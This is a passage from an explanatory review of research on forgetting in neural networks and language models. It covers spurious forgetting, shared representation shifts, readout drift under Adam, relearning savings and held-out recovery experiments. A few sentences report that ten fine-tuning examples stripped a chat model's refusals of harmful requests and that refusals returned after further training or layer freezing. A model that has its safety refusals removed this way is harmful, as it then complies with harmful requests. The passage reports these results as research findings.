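A recovery of this kind avoids both weaknesses of a probe. The experimenter trains nothing, and the model produces the answer with its own readout, so the skill must be present in a form the model can use. However, the new prompt must not add worked examples or hints, because the model may then be learning the task from them. A failure to recover the skill is also hard to interpret, since another wording might have worked.

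The idea of a misjudged task also fits the sentiment models that Ruscio and colleagues studied. Those models had lost the tendency to answer with a sentiment label more than the ability to choose between the two labels.

### Facts that survive the loss of a task

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between a model's knowledge and its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They argue that much apparent forgetting is a loss of alignment rather than knowledge, and built a dataset to separate the two.

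The dataset describes fictitious people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Zheng and colleagues first pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it the question-and-answer task but no new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people absent from the earlier training data, so it had to learn new facts as well.

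Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the last stage, then slowly rose to about 20%. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so little training could erase facts about 100,000 people. To check, they ran a held-out recovery test on copies of the model from different points in training, retraining each copy for one epoch on questions about half of the original people.

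Accuracy on the held-out half was close to 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and still 96% for the copy taken at the end. The facts were arbitrary, so the retraining could not have taught the model these answers. If anything, the comparison understates the recovery, because the forgetful model's answers counted as correct if the first token (a word or piece of a word) was right, while the retrained copies had to get the whole answer right.

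This is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than the results from probes on pictures. Unlike a new prompt, it requires retraining, but the retraining seems to have restored only the ability to answer this kind of question. The objection from Hess and colleagues doesn't apply, because learning about new people cannot supply facts about the old ones.

Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern outside the synthetic data, where it is harder to interpret. After ten training examples had removed a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, ten examples of refusals restored them to about 99% on a standard test. But refusing is a single, simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it afresh. In another test, a model was trained on eight tasks in turn. Its score on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again while the model trained on a later one.

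### Freezing the lower layers

To find out what the first 150 steps had done, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which each stage of training had moved the weights. The early steps on the new people moved the weights within almost the same set of directions as learning the question-and-answer task had. The loss for the old task also sloped the opposite way from the loss for the new one. They infer that the early steps undid the old alignment. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

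They also analysed a simplified network of L linear layers, each of which adds its output to its input. If training changes each layer's weights by at most ε, and the weights themselves have size at most δ, then the final representation moves by no more than

Lε(1 + δ)^(L − 1) ‖X⁰‖

where ‖X⁰‖ is the size of the input. Small changes in many layers can add up to a large shift at the output, so holding some layers fixed should reduce it. The formula limits how far the representation moves, but it does not say whether the facts survive the move, and real language models are not linear. It gives a reason to try freezing layers, and the experiments have to show whether that works.

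In the biography test, freezing the lower layers and stopping once the model had learned the new people raised final accuracy on the old people from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new people stayed above 99%. This was the best result of any method tested that stored no old data. The next best reached 23%, and elastic weight consolidation reached only 13% at that level of new learning. Replaying 20% of the old data raised accuracy to 77%. The 44% from freezing was still less than half the accuracy that retraining had shown the ordinary model could reach.

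The benefit of freezing layers depended on how much the model still had to learn. When Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom six layers before training the chat model on the ten harmful examples, it complied with about 1% of harmful requests, compared with nearly 100% without freezing. With three layers frozen, the rate was still 80%. When the model had to learn revised facts, freezing one layer after the first round of edits raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six throughout lowered it to 51%. Frozen layers cannot learn, so freezing them to protect the old alignment can also make it harder for the model to learn new facts.

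Palit and colleagues have since confirmed the main result using their own fictitious biographies. In one experiment, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then partly returned while it trained only on new people, so the facts that returned must have survived in the weights. With further training, recall slowly and permanently declined again.

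## The case that forgetting is two processes, one reversible and one not

In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, old facts returned while the model was training only on new people, so those facts cannot have been erased. Recall then declined permanently, which suppression alone does not explain.

Palit and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the facts but can be undone. At the same time, they argue, it makes a small, separate change to each representation, and these changes build up and gradually destroy the facts.

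### How the new answers determine what is lost

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two sets of 2,000 fictitious people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using the first for people in A and the second for people in B. Once the model knew every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people without replay.

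When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned half of the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered before slowly declining to 29% after 1,200 steps.

Even at the lowest point, the model scored the correct answer above every other answer in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. It got most of them wrong because it had started to score answers from B's half even higher.

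### A minimal model of the collapse

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that shows the same three phases. It stores each fact as a link between a key, which stands for the question, and one of 32 possible answers. The key is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, and e is a random direction specific to one fact. In a language model, the shared part would correspond to the common wording of questions about birthplaces, and the individual part to the person's name. α is the strength of the shared part. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the main simulations used 0.5.

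A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden representation h. The network then normalizes h by rescaling it to a fixed length, and a readout turns the result into a score for each answer.

Training on a new fact b also moves the representation of an old fact a, by an amount proportional to the overlap of their keys times the error on b. The same product of overlap and error determined the damage in the two-weight example. The random parts of two keys are almost at right angles when the keys have many dimensions, so any two keys overlap by about α. Averaged over all the new facts, the old representation therefore moves at the rate

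dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, expressed as the slope of their loss with respect to their representations. The right-hand side does not depend on which old fact is involved, so all the old representations move together.

This movement is large only if the errors on the new facts push in the same direction. At first, the network spreads its guesses about new keys over both halves of the answers. If the correct answers all lie in B's half, every error pushes towards that half, so the average push is large. The pushes mostly cancel if they lie in both halves.

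A common shift in scores can hide a fact. Suppose the correct answer to a question about A scores 6, the next best answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 2. Adding 5 to every score in B's half raises the 2 to 7, so the network now gives a wrong answer. The correct answer still scores higher than the next best in A's half, 6 to 3, and removing the shift would make it the top answer again. In the simulations, recall of A fell to 17% at the lowest point, while 93% of the correct answers still ranked first within their own half.

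### Why the shift reverses

Normalization first makes the collapse worse. Suppose a representation has an individual part of length 1, which contains what distinguishes one fact from another, and the common shift adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is now √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the individual part to about 0.45.

Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage helps the network with the new facts because their individual parts still point to wrong answers, so gradient descent increases the shift further. Once the network has learned each new fact, these parts point to the right answers and shrinking them does harm, so gradient descent reduces the shift. Because old and new facts share the shift, the old facts become readable again too.

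With the simplifying assumption that all the new representations have the same shift and individual parts of the same length, Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σG − sM) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here s is the length of the shift, σ is the length of the individual parts, and d is the number of hidden units. G measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and M measures the same for the individual parts. G starts out positive but soon falls almost to zero, because the shared direction can only move predictions from one half to the other. While the individual parts favour wrong answers, M is negative, and this makes s grow. The shift starts to shrink roughly when M turns positive. A fuller version of the equation, without the simplifying assumption, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

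The reversal comes late because the network learns individual facts slowly. The error shared by the new facts affects every representation with weight α, while a single fact's own error affects its representation with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α at 0.5 and 128 new facts, the shared error has 64 times the weight.

Each ingredient was necessary. When the keys had only a weak shared part, or when the new answers came from both halves, only gradual forgetting remained. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αG, which has no term to reverse the shift. Recall of A then collapsed and never recovered.

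In the equation, recovery depends on progress on the new facts rather than on the number of steps, and the transformer's results matched this. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point of recall anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This percentage did change with the number of new facts, as it did in the minimal model.

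### What does not come back

The individual movements of the old representations have no such restoring force. They depend on small chance overlaps between particular old and new keys, and they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the minimal network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer belonging to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer belonging to a random new fact.

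Palit and colleagues separated the two processes by intervening on each. When recall was at its lowest, removing the shared part of the change to the first layer raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 91%, and the individual changes account for the remaining 9%. When they blocked the shared change throughout training, the collapse never happened, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, no better than the 51% reached without the block, so the collapse itself had done no lasting harm.

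Replay also affected the two processes differently. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A little replay seems to counter the common shift but do little to protect individual facts.

Part of the bias towards the new answers also remains in the readout, which the normalization step doesn't correct because the readout comes after it. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

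For each attribute, the researchers averaged the change in the transformer's answer scores over all the facts in A about that attribute, then subtracted the average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. But it makes the two processes look more separate than they are. The average change alone caused a shallower collapse than the real one, because in the real one it also brought many facts close to failing, and the individual changes then made them fail.

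### The test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues had designed the transformer's data so that the model would meet the theory's conditions. For a harder test, they used OLMo 2 1B, a language model of about a billion weights, pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real-world facts, of which the model recalled 87%, and fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old answers.

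One set of new facts described invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random. The other matched real but little-known products to their manufacturers. A product's name is often a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the theory predicts that the shared direction will keep helping with these facts and that the shift will not reverse.

The researchers also tried to remove the shift from the weights. The update to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction of input to one direction of output, with a singular value that measures its strength. While the new errors agree, the shared change should make up most of the strongest pattern, called the top singular direction. The researchers removed this pattern from the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's layers. As a control, they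 removed a random pattern of the same size.

| Recall of old facts (87% before fine-tuning) | Fine-tuned model | Top direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

As predicted, recall returned by itself only with the invented people. The return was modest, and at step 400 the edit still recovered far more than continued training had. With the products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact, but most of the lost facts were still recoverable.

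Restoring facts this way is weaker evidence that they were still stored than it may seem, because computing the update requires the original weights. Subtracting the whole update would restore every fact, even if fine-tuning had erased them all. But the top direction held only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update, so most of the change remained. The edit also removed some new learning, cutting recall of the invented people from 90% to 40% at step 400. Still, it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When both models knew 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%.

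Palit and colleagues call their minimal model deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, although they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model, and the invented people and the products differ in other ways besides whether their names hint at the answers. The evidence for two processes is therefore strong in the small networks but promising and thin in language models in general.

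### Recovery through an unrelated task

Old associations can also return without replay in a network that has no normalization. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a small network on one task, disrupted it, and then trained it on an unrelated task. Performance on the first task usually improved briefly.

In their geometric explanation, the weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. After learning the first task, the network is at point A. Forgetting moves it a distance r to point B. Training on the unrelated task then moves it towards point C, which is a distance d from A. In a space with many dimensions, the directions from A to B and from A to C are almost certainly close to perpendicular. Moving from B towards C therefore reverses part of the step from A to B, so the network at first gets closer to A.

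The first move brings the network closer to A unless B lies within an angle θ of the direction from A to C, where cos θ is the distance from A to B divided by the distance from A to C. If C is 2.61 times as far from A as B is, θ is 67.5 degrees. A random B falls within that angle 37.5% of the time in two dimensions, but less than once in a thousand times in 100 dimensions.

The experiments showed a much weaker effect. The network learned 100 pairs of patterns, then five new pairs, then another five. After one epoch on the last five, performance on the original pairs had improved in 241 of 380 runs, or 63%. By the sixth epoch, fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement. When Harvey and Stone disrupted the weights with random noise of similar size instead, 65% of runs improved after one epoch, and more than half still showed an improvement throughout all 50 epochs. They counted how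 often performance improved, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Real training does not move straight toward a fixed point, and it may settle on a nearby solution that keeps most of the earlier displacement, which could explain why the effect was weak. The result still shows that some forgetting is a displacement that unrelated learning can partly reverse. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the data that caused the displacement also reversed it, which requires a more specific mechanism.

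### Repairing a model by removing the weak directions

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also repair a fine-tuned model by editing its update, but they do the opposite of Palit and colleagues by keeping the strongest singular directions and discarding the rest. They assume that the strong directions hold what the model learned about the new task, and that the many weak ones are noise from training on small random batches. For a square matrix, their rule discards every direction whose singular value is below about 2.86 times the median. In one layer they examined, this left 30 of 3,072 directions.

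They fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion weights on seven tasks each and tested every fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. After training on medical questions, one model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 93% to 1%. On average, the repair reversed 81% of the damage and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. It also recovered some lost safety behaviour. One model refused 88% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on a pronoun puzzle, 75.5% afterwards and 84% after the repair.

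Removing the strongest direction and removing the weakest ones can both bring back old abilities, partly because Abro and Tahir's edit undoes most of the fine-tuning. In two cases they examined closely, it left only 31% and 19% of the update's size. Averaging the old and new weights reversed 76% of the damage, which is within the margin of error of their method's result. Their edit was clearly better at keeping the incidental improvements that fine-tuning had made on other benchmarks, retaining 73% of them compared with 56% for averaging. Still, the recovery of lost abilities is poor evidence that the damage sits specifically in the weak directions, or that the abilities survived in the fine-tuned weights.

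Timing may be another reason. Palit and colleagues found that the top direction matches the common shift best when recall is lowest. In a version of their transformer with the usual additional layers, the cosine similarity between the two (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.97 at that point to 0.49 after 1,200 steps. Once a model has learned its task, the strong directions may mostly encode the task itself.

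### Forgetting in the weights of unused words

A third set of experiments seems to contradict the idea that the shift is easy to remove. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several language models, including OLMo 2 1B, on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English text and code. To locate the damage, they froze one group of weights at a time during training.

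A language model's readout has a separate row of weights for each token. The readout weights with the smallest typical gradients belong mostly to tokens that are rare in the new text. Freezing these weights prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models and did not slow their learning of Korean. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network prevented at most 12% of the forgetting.

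The explanation lies in how training treats a token that never appears. At every position in the text, the model gives each token some probability, and gradient descent lowers the probability of every token except the correct one. An English word that is absent from Korean text is pushed down every time and never pushed up. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, rescales it. Adam changes a weight by roughly

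η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant. If the gradient is always 0.0000001, then m and √v both equal that number. With the usual ε of 0.00000001, the step for this tiny gradient is still 91% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts the step to about a thousandth of the learning rate.

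Han and colleagues made that change for the readout alone. It prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights, usually without impairing the new learning. In one of the smaller models, two of six runs benefited little and learned less Korean.

Editing the rows for absent tokens after training did not repair the forgetting. These rows had moved largely in one common direction, which accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared size of their change in the Korean runs. Removing some or all of this common movement recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and only 0.7% in OLMo. Removing all of it also damaged the models' Korean. When the researchers instead removed the rest of the change, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. They infer that the rest of the change compensates for the common movement, so removing the common movement leaves the compensation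 with nothing to correct, and removing the rest destroys the compensation.

### Whether the results conflict

Han and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the training data largely determine where forgetting happens. When they fine-tuned two models on English instructions, freezing the whole readout prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing one type of layer in the body prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. When they fine-tuned the same models on Korean instructions, slowing the readout prevented about 30%. The comparison is imperfect because they used the same learning rate for both languages in only one of the models.

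However, Palit and colleagues' data did have the problem of absent words to some extent, since none of the new answers shared a first token with the old ones and the fine-tuning text repeated a few sentence patterns. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, the readout weights for the old answers should have drifted. Yet Palit and colleagues raised recall in OLMo from 28% to 77% by editing only the body and leaving the readout as fine-tuning had made it, so drift in the readout cannot have been the main cause of the collapse.

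The amount of training may explain the difference. Adam moves a weight by up to the learning rate at each step, so drift in one direction grows with both the rate and the number of steps. Recall in OLMo was lowest after about 2.6 million tokens of new facts. Han and colleagues tried to repair the same model after it had trained on 60 million tokens of Korean at ten times the learning rate. Training length alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because repair recovered only 1.7% in another of their models after 6.7 million tokens.

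Palit and colleagues may also have underestimated the readout's role. They found that the readout weights for A's answers changed by only about 10% by the end of fine-tuning, but they measured this in the minimal network, which they trained with plain gradient descent. Without Adam's rescaling, tiny gradients cause tiny changes in the weights. The lasting bias they found in the readout is a small version of the drift that Han and colleagues describe.

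The two edits also changed different weights. Palit and colleagues removed a direction from every matrix in the body, whereas Han and colleagues removed one from the rows of absent tokens in the readout. The second edit's failure therefore does not refute the first edit's success. It is also weak evidence about whether the models still stored their English, because a repair can fail whether the English was erased or only suppressed. Applying the body edit to the Korean-trained models would test this directly. If English returned, the common shift would extend well beyond artificial facts, and if it did not, the reversible part of forgetting may be confined to short fine-tuning on narrow data.

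## Whether fast relearning proves that something was kept

When a forgotten skill returns after a few training steps, the network may not have kept it, because networks can also learn some new material that quickly. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that the skill was kept unless it is compared with how fast the network learns something new.

### Ebbinghaus's savings method

In *Memory*, his 1885 account of experiments on himself, Hermann Ebbinghaus tried to measure memories too weak to recall by how much work it took to learn the material again. Psychologists of his time disagreed about what happened to such memories. Some thought that old images last but newer ones cover them, others that they sink until only a tendency to re-create them remains, and others that they break into parts. Ebbinghaus thought introspection could not settle this, because nobody can inspect a memory that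 no longer comes to mind.

Ebbinghaus memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight lists to a test, until he could recite each one twice without a mistake. After a set interval he relearned them to the same standard. Across 163 of these tests, he saved 58% of the original learning time after 19 minutes, about half after an hour, a third after a day and a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

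Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show when the saving can serve as a direct reading of memory. Suppose that study adds strength to a memory at a constant rate ν, so that a list learned in L seconds has strength νL. After a delay a share f of that strength remains, and relearning has to supply the rest in a time Lₜ:

νLₜ = νL(1 − f)

Rearranging gives (L − Lₜ)/L = f. The left-hand side is the saving, so the saving equals the share of the memory that survived, however strong the memory was at first. Ebbinghaus's data support the assumption of a constant rate. Without any fitting, that assumption predicts 99.75% of the variation in his relearning times after different amounts of first-day practice.

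Gradient descent usually breaks this assumption, because its steps shrink as the error shrinks. The earlier network with two weights, which learned item A (input (1, 0), target 1) and then item B (input (0.6, 0.8), target −0.4), ended with an error of 0.6 on A. A network that starts with both weights at zero and learns only B ends at (−0.24, −0.32), with an error of 1.24 on A, so having learned A first roughly halves the error.

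Suppose each training step on A removes 20% of the remaining error. A network that learned A before needs 9 steps to get its error below 0.1, while one that didn't needs 12, so the saving is 25%. Getting the error below 0.001 takes 29 steps instead of 32, a saving of only 9%. The network retained the same amount in both cases, and only the target error changed. A saving is therefore better evidence that a network retained something than of how much it retained.

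### Relearning the sums

To look for savings in the addition network, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained it for 40 epochs on the ones problems and then 40 on the twos. Afterward, it got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three epochs and 97.5% after five.

Over the same five epochs, the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen, so the steep early rise is not evidence that it had retained anything about the ones. Over the first 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, which does show a saving from the earlier training.

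Hetherington and Seidenberg checked that the threes were as easy to learn as the ones by training a fresh network on the same mixture from the start. They found no significant difference between the two sets in the size of the errors or the share of correct answers, which rules out the ones simply being easier sums. The comparison doesn't show whether the original network remembered particular sums or had benefited from practice with the digit 1 and with answers such as 2, which no threes problem needs.

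### Why relearning some items restores others

A network can also recover items it isn't retrained on. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits, then taught it five new ones without practicing the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original associations, the error on the other 50 at first fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained it on 10 and tested the other 90. Because the strings were random, the network could not have worked out the other associations from the retrained ones.

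Each connection in this network had two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero. Hinton and Plaut wanted the fast weights to bring back old memories for a while without permanently damaging the new ones. Their explanation of the recovery applies equally to a network with ordinary weights.

In a linear network with two weights, the pairs of weights that give the right answer for one item form a straight line. The line is w₁ = 1 for item A above and 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = −0.4 for item B. The lines cross at (1, −1.25), the only point that solves both items.

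Suppose a random disturbance moves the weights from there to (2, −0.25), where the error is 1 on A and 1.4 on B. Retraining on A moves the weights straight to A's line at (1, −0.25). The error on B falls to 0.8, although the network had no further training on B.

Other disturbances have the opposite result. At (2, −2.25) the error on B is 0.2, and retraining on A raises it to 0.8. The two crossing lines divide the plane into two wide wedges and two narrow ones. In a wide wedge, a small move towards one line is also a move towards the other, while in a narrow wedge it is a move away from the other. With these two lines, about 70% of random disturbances land in a wide wedge. The size of the disturbance doesn't change this percentage, which surprised Hinton and Plaut, who had expected the effect only near the solution. If the lines crossed at right angles, all four wedges would be equal and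 retraining on A would not affect B.

For larger linear networks, Hinton and Plaut calculated how much an unretrained item should improve at the start of retraining on other items. The improvement depends on the overlap between two items' gradients, relative to a gradient's overlap with itself. If the inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, two inputs share half of their active units on average, which gives a factor of 0.5. The errors on the two items come from disturbances to the weights on their active units, and half of those weights are the same, which gives another factor of 0.5. Multiplying the two factors gives an expected overlap of 0.25.

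If 50 of 100 items are retrained, each unretrained item gains 0.25 from each of the 50, or 12.5 in total. Each retrained item gains 1 from its own gradient and 0.25 from each of the other 49, or 13.25 in total. The unretrained items therefore improve about 94% as much as the retrained ones at first (12.5/13.25). If only 10 items were retrained, the other 90 would at first improve about 77% as much as those 10 (2.5/3.25).

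These ratios hold only for the earliest steps. Retraining soon removes the part of the disturbance that affects the retrained items, and what remains lies increasingly in directions orthogonal to those items' gradients.

The figure of 0.25 also depends on the inputs being 0s and 1s. If input values average zero, two random input patterns in a large network are almost at right angles, and retraining one item improves another by an amount inversely proportional to the number of input units. But a larger network can hold proportionally more items. If it does, retraining a fixed fraction of them gives the rest the same relative improvement as in a small network.

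### How much comes back, and when it does not

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out how much recovery is left when relearning is complete. They considered a linear network with n weights that has learned two groups of random associations, no more than n in all. Random noise then disturbs the weights equally in every direction, and the network relearns one group, of n₂ associations. With inputs of unit variance and noise of length 1, the squared error on each association in the other group falls on average by

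n₂ / n

Under this scaling the squared error before relearning averages 1, so n₂/n is also the share of the error that relearning removes.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Relearning n₂ associations corrects the weights in n₂ independent directions out of n. Because the noise is spread evenly over all n directions, this correction removes n₂/n of its squared length, and the noise left over causes the remaining error.

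Stone and Jupp also proved that relearning one group is always more likely to help the other than to harm it. If each group's size is a fixed fraction of n, the chance of a benefit approaches 100% as the network grows. With two weights and one association in each group, the chance was 68%. In simulations with 100 weights and 50 associations in each group, the other group's error fell by about half on average, and the results varied little from run to run. This recovery lasts, unlike the brief gains from unrelated training in Harvey and Stone's experiments.

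Relearning some associations restores the others less when the network has spare weights. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 of its 100 associations, the error on the other 10 falls by 90%. If the network has 1,000 weights, that error falls by only 9%, because most of the noise in the weights lies in directions that the relearned associations don't constrain.

A language model has far more weights than the number of facts anyone is likely to retrain it on, so the formula, taken literally, predicts almost no recovery of held-out facts. Yet Zheng and colleagues restored nearly all their held-out biographical facts by retraining a model on half of the people. The most likely reason is that training on new facts, unlike adding random noise, disturbs the weights more in some directions than in others. If most of the damage lies along a few directions that all the old facts share, like the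 common shift that Palit and colleagues found, retraining on some of the facts can undo it for the rest. Held-out recovery therefore depends on how the damage is distributed as well as on what survived it.

Stone and Jupp describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers learned the positions of letters on a rearranged keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions brought back others, although not every similar study has found this effect.

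### Other explanations for fast relearning

A network may relearn a task quickly because training has given it general features that help with any similar task. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an image network to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They introduced the questions one at a time and kept training the network on the earlier ones. It learned the second question more slowly than the first, but from the third onwards each new question took less training than the one before. This speedup cannot have come from memory of the new questions, because the network had not been trained on them before.

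The network also needed less training each time it returned to an old question. But new questions became easier too, so memory of the old question alone cannot explain the drop in training time from one session to the next. The control is a network with the same general experience that never learned the item, like the one Hess and colleagues trained on every task but one. If both networks take equally long to learn the item, general features explain the speed.

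In a held-out test, the network may infer the missing answers from the relearning data instead of remembering them. Assigning the answers at random removes any rule to infer, but retraining can still raise the score by teaching the network which answers are possible, which improves its guesses. A stricter control is to train a network that never learned the facts on the same relearning data and test it on the same held-out items. That network can only infer or guess, so only the original network's lead over it counts as recovery. Researchers who study unlearning also test held-out facts to check whether a model still has the knowledge they tried to remove.

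The remaining possibility is that the network learns new material just as quickly. Hetherington and Seidenberg describe a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 short English words. Twenty training trials on PINT damaged its pronunciation of TINT, and two trials on TINT brought the error below its original level. They present this as rapid relearning, but they do not report how many trials the network would have needed to learn a similar word for the first time, and two may have been enough.

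The control for relearning speed is how fast the network learns equally hard new items with the same training settings. Items that look alike may not be equally hard. A surer method is to repeat the experiment with the roles swapped, so that each item is forgotten in one run and new in the other, and any difference in difficulty cancels out.

### A test with matched histories

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, combined most of these controls in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. Zhou invented facts that linked a name to an answer, such as "the element of Myrorak is zoridium", and varied each fact's history across training runs.

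In the "learned" history, the model trained on the fact itself. In the "control" history, it trained on Myrorak with a registry code and zoridium with some other name, but never on the two together. In the "wrong" history, it learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium. The experiment rotated every fact through all the histories, so the facts in each history were equally difficult.

All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without replay. After 100 steps, Zhou copied each model and retrained the copies on one original fact at a time, using the same two sentences regardless of the model's training history. Anything that could be inferred from those sentences was therefore available to every model.

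Each question had eight valid answers. Zhou measured the log-odds of the right one,

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is its share of the probability that the model gave to the eight. The score for each history was the rise in log-odds from its own starting point, averaged over five moments in the first 16 updates. Zhou ran a main experiment with the learned and control histories and a second with all three, and tested 192 facts in three training runs with different random seeds.

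| Comparison | Extra gain in log-odds | Runs clearly above zero | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned over control, main experiment | 0.177 | 3 of 3 | 18% |
| Learned over control, second experiment | 0.170 | 2 of 3 | 19% |
| Wrong over control | −0.002 | 0 of 3 | −5% |
| Learned over wrong | 0.171 | 3 of 3 | 24% |

An extra gain of 0.177 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19. Models in the learned and control histories had equal exposure to the names, the answers and the style of the sentences, so general familiarity with these cannot explain the difference, and something about the link between the name and the answer had survived.

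The wrong history tests whether practice in answering a particular question helps, whatever the answer. Zhou found no sign that it does, but the wrong answer may have competed with the right one during relearning and hidden a benefit. That competition would also exaggerate the learned history's lead over the wrong one, so Zhou treats the measured lead as an upper limit.

The last column of the table compares the saving with the number of updates needed to teach the model a separate set of facts it had never seen. Those facts took between 3.7 and 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. In the main experiment, having learned a fact before saved about 0.69 of an update, which gives the 18%. This estimate is less secure than the log-odds, because it compares different facts, and in one of the three runs the margin of error included no saving. New facts also took no more than four updates,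 so relearning a forgotten fact that quickly doesn't by itself show that any of it was kept.

The weak point of the experiment is that the models had only partly forgotten. Before relearning began, the learned history was still ahead of the control by about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the size of the saving. Subtracting each history's starting level removes this head start, but a different starting level could also change how fast a model improves. It did so at the beginning of the stream, before any forgetting, when the learned history gained 4.89 less than the control because a model that still knows a fact has little left to gain.

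Zhou adjusted for the head start in two ways, and the saving stayed positive in all three runs. Both adjustments may depend on extrapolation, because few facts started at the same level in the two histories. It is more reassuring that the saving stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250, while the head start shrank and then grew again. If the head start had produced the saving, the two should have changed together.

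Zhou had planned to compare the histories only once the models' answers were nearly indistinguishable, but the distance between them never fell to the preset limit of 0.03. That limit turned out to be unreachable, since even two models with identical histories and different random seeds were 0.04 apart.

Attempts to force deeper forgetting also failed. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate cut the head start to about 0.09, but only by reducing models with both histories to guessing and ruining their ability to predict text. Zhou excluded those models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fact would still be easier to relearn after a working model had completely forgotten it.

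## What makes further training erase more or less

Zhou's models had only partly forgotten, and the three accounts imply different outcomes if the training had been longer or harsher. If new training only suppresses old information, that information should survive any amount of training, but if Palit and colleagues are right that individual facts slowly erode, enough training should erase them. Researchers have measured how the damage varies with a model's size, its pretraining, the learning rate and the training method, but almost all of them measured accuracy or loss rather than stored information.

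### Model size and the length of pretraining

Early evidence from image classifiers suggested that larger models forget less. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained classifiers of several sizes on about 14 million pictures, then trained them on five categories and afterwards on five others. Learning the second set reduced accuracy on the first by about 6.5% in a model with 5.7 million weights, but by less than 0.5% in a model with 86.7 million.

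Larger networks forgot less than smaller ones only if they had been pretrained. Networks that started from random weights forgot more than pretrained ones, even when the researchers cut short the pretrained networks' training on the first task so that both kinds started out equally accurate. In the larger pretrained models, the representations of different categories also overlapped less, which fits French's explanation of interference. Longer pretraining never made the forgetting worse.

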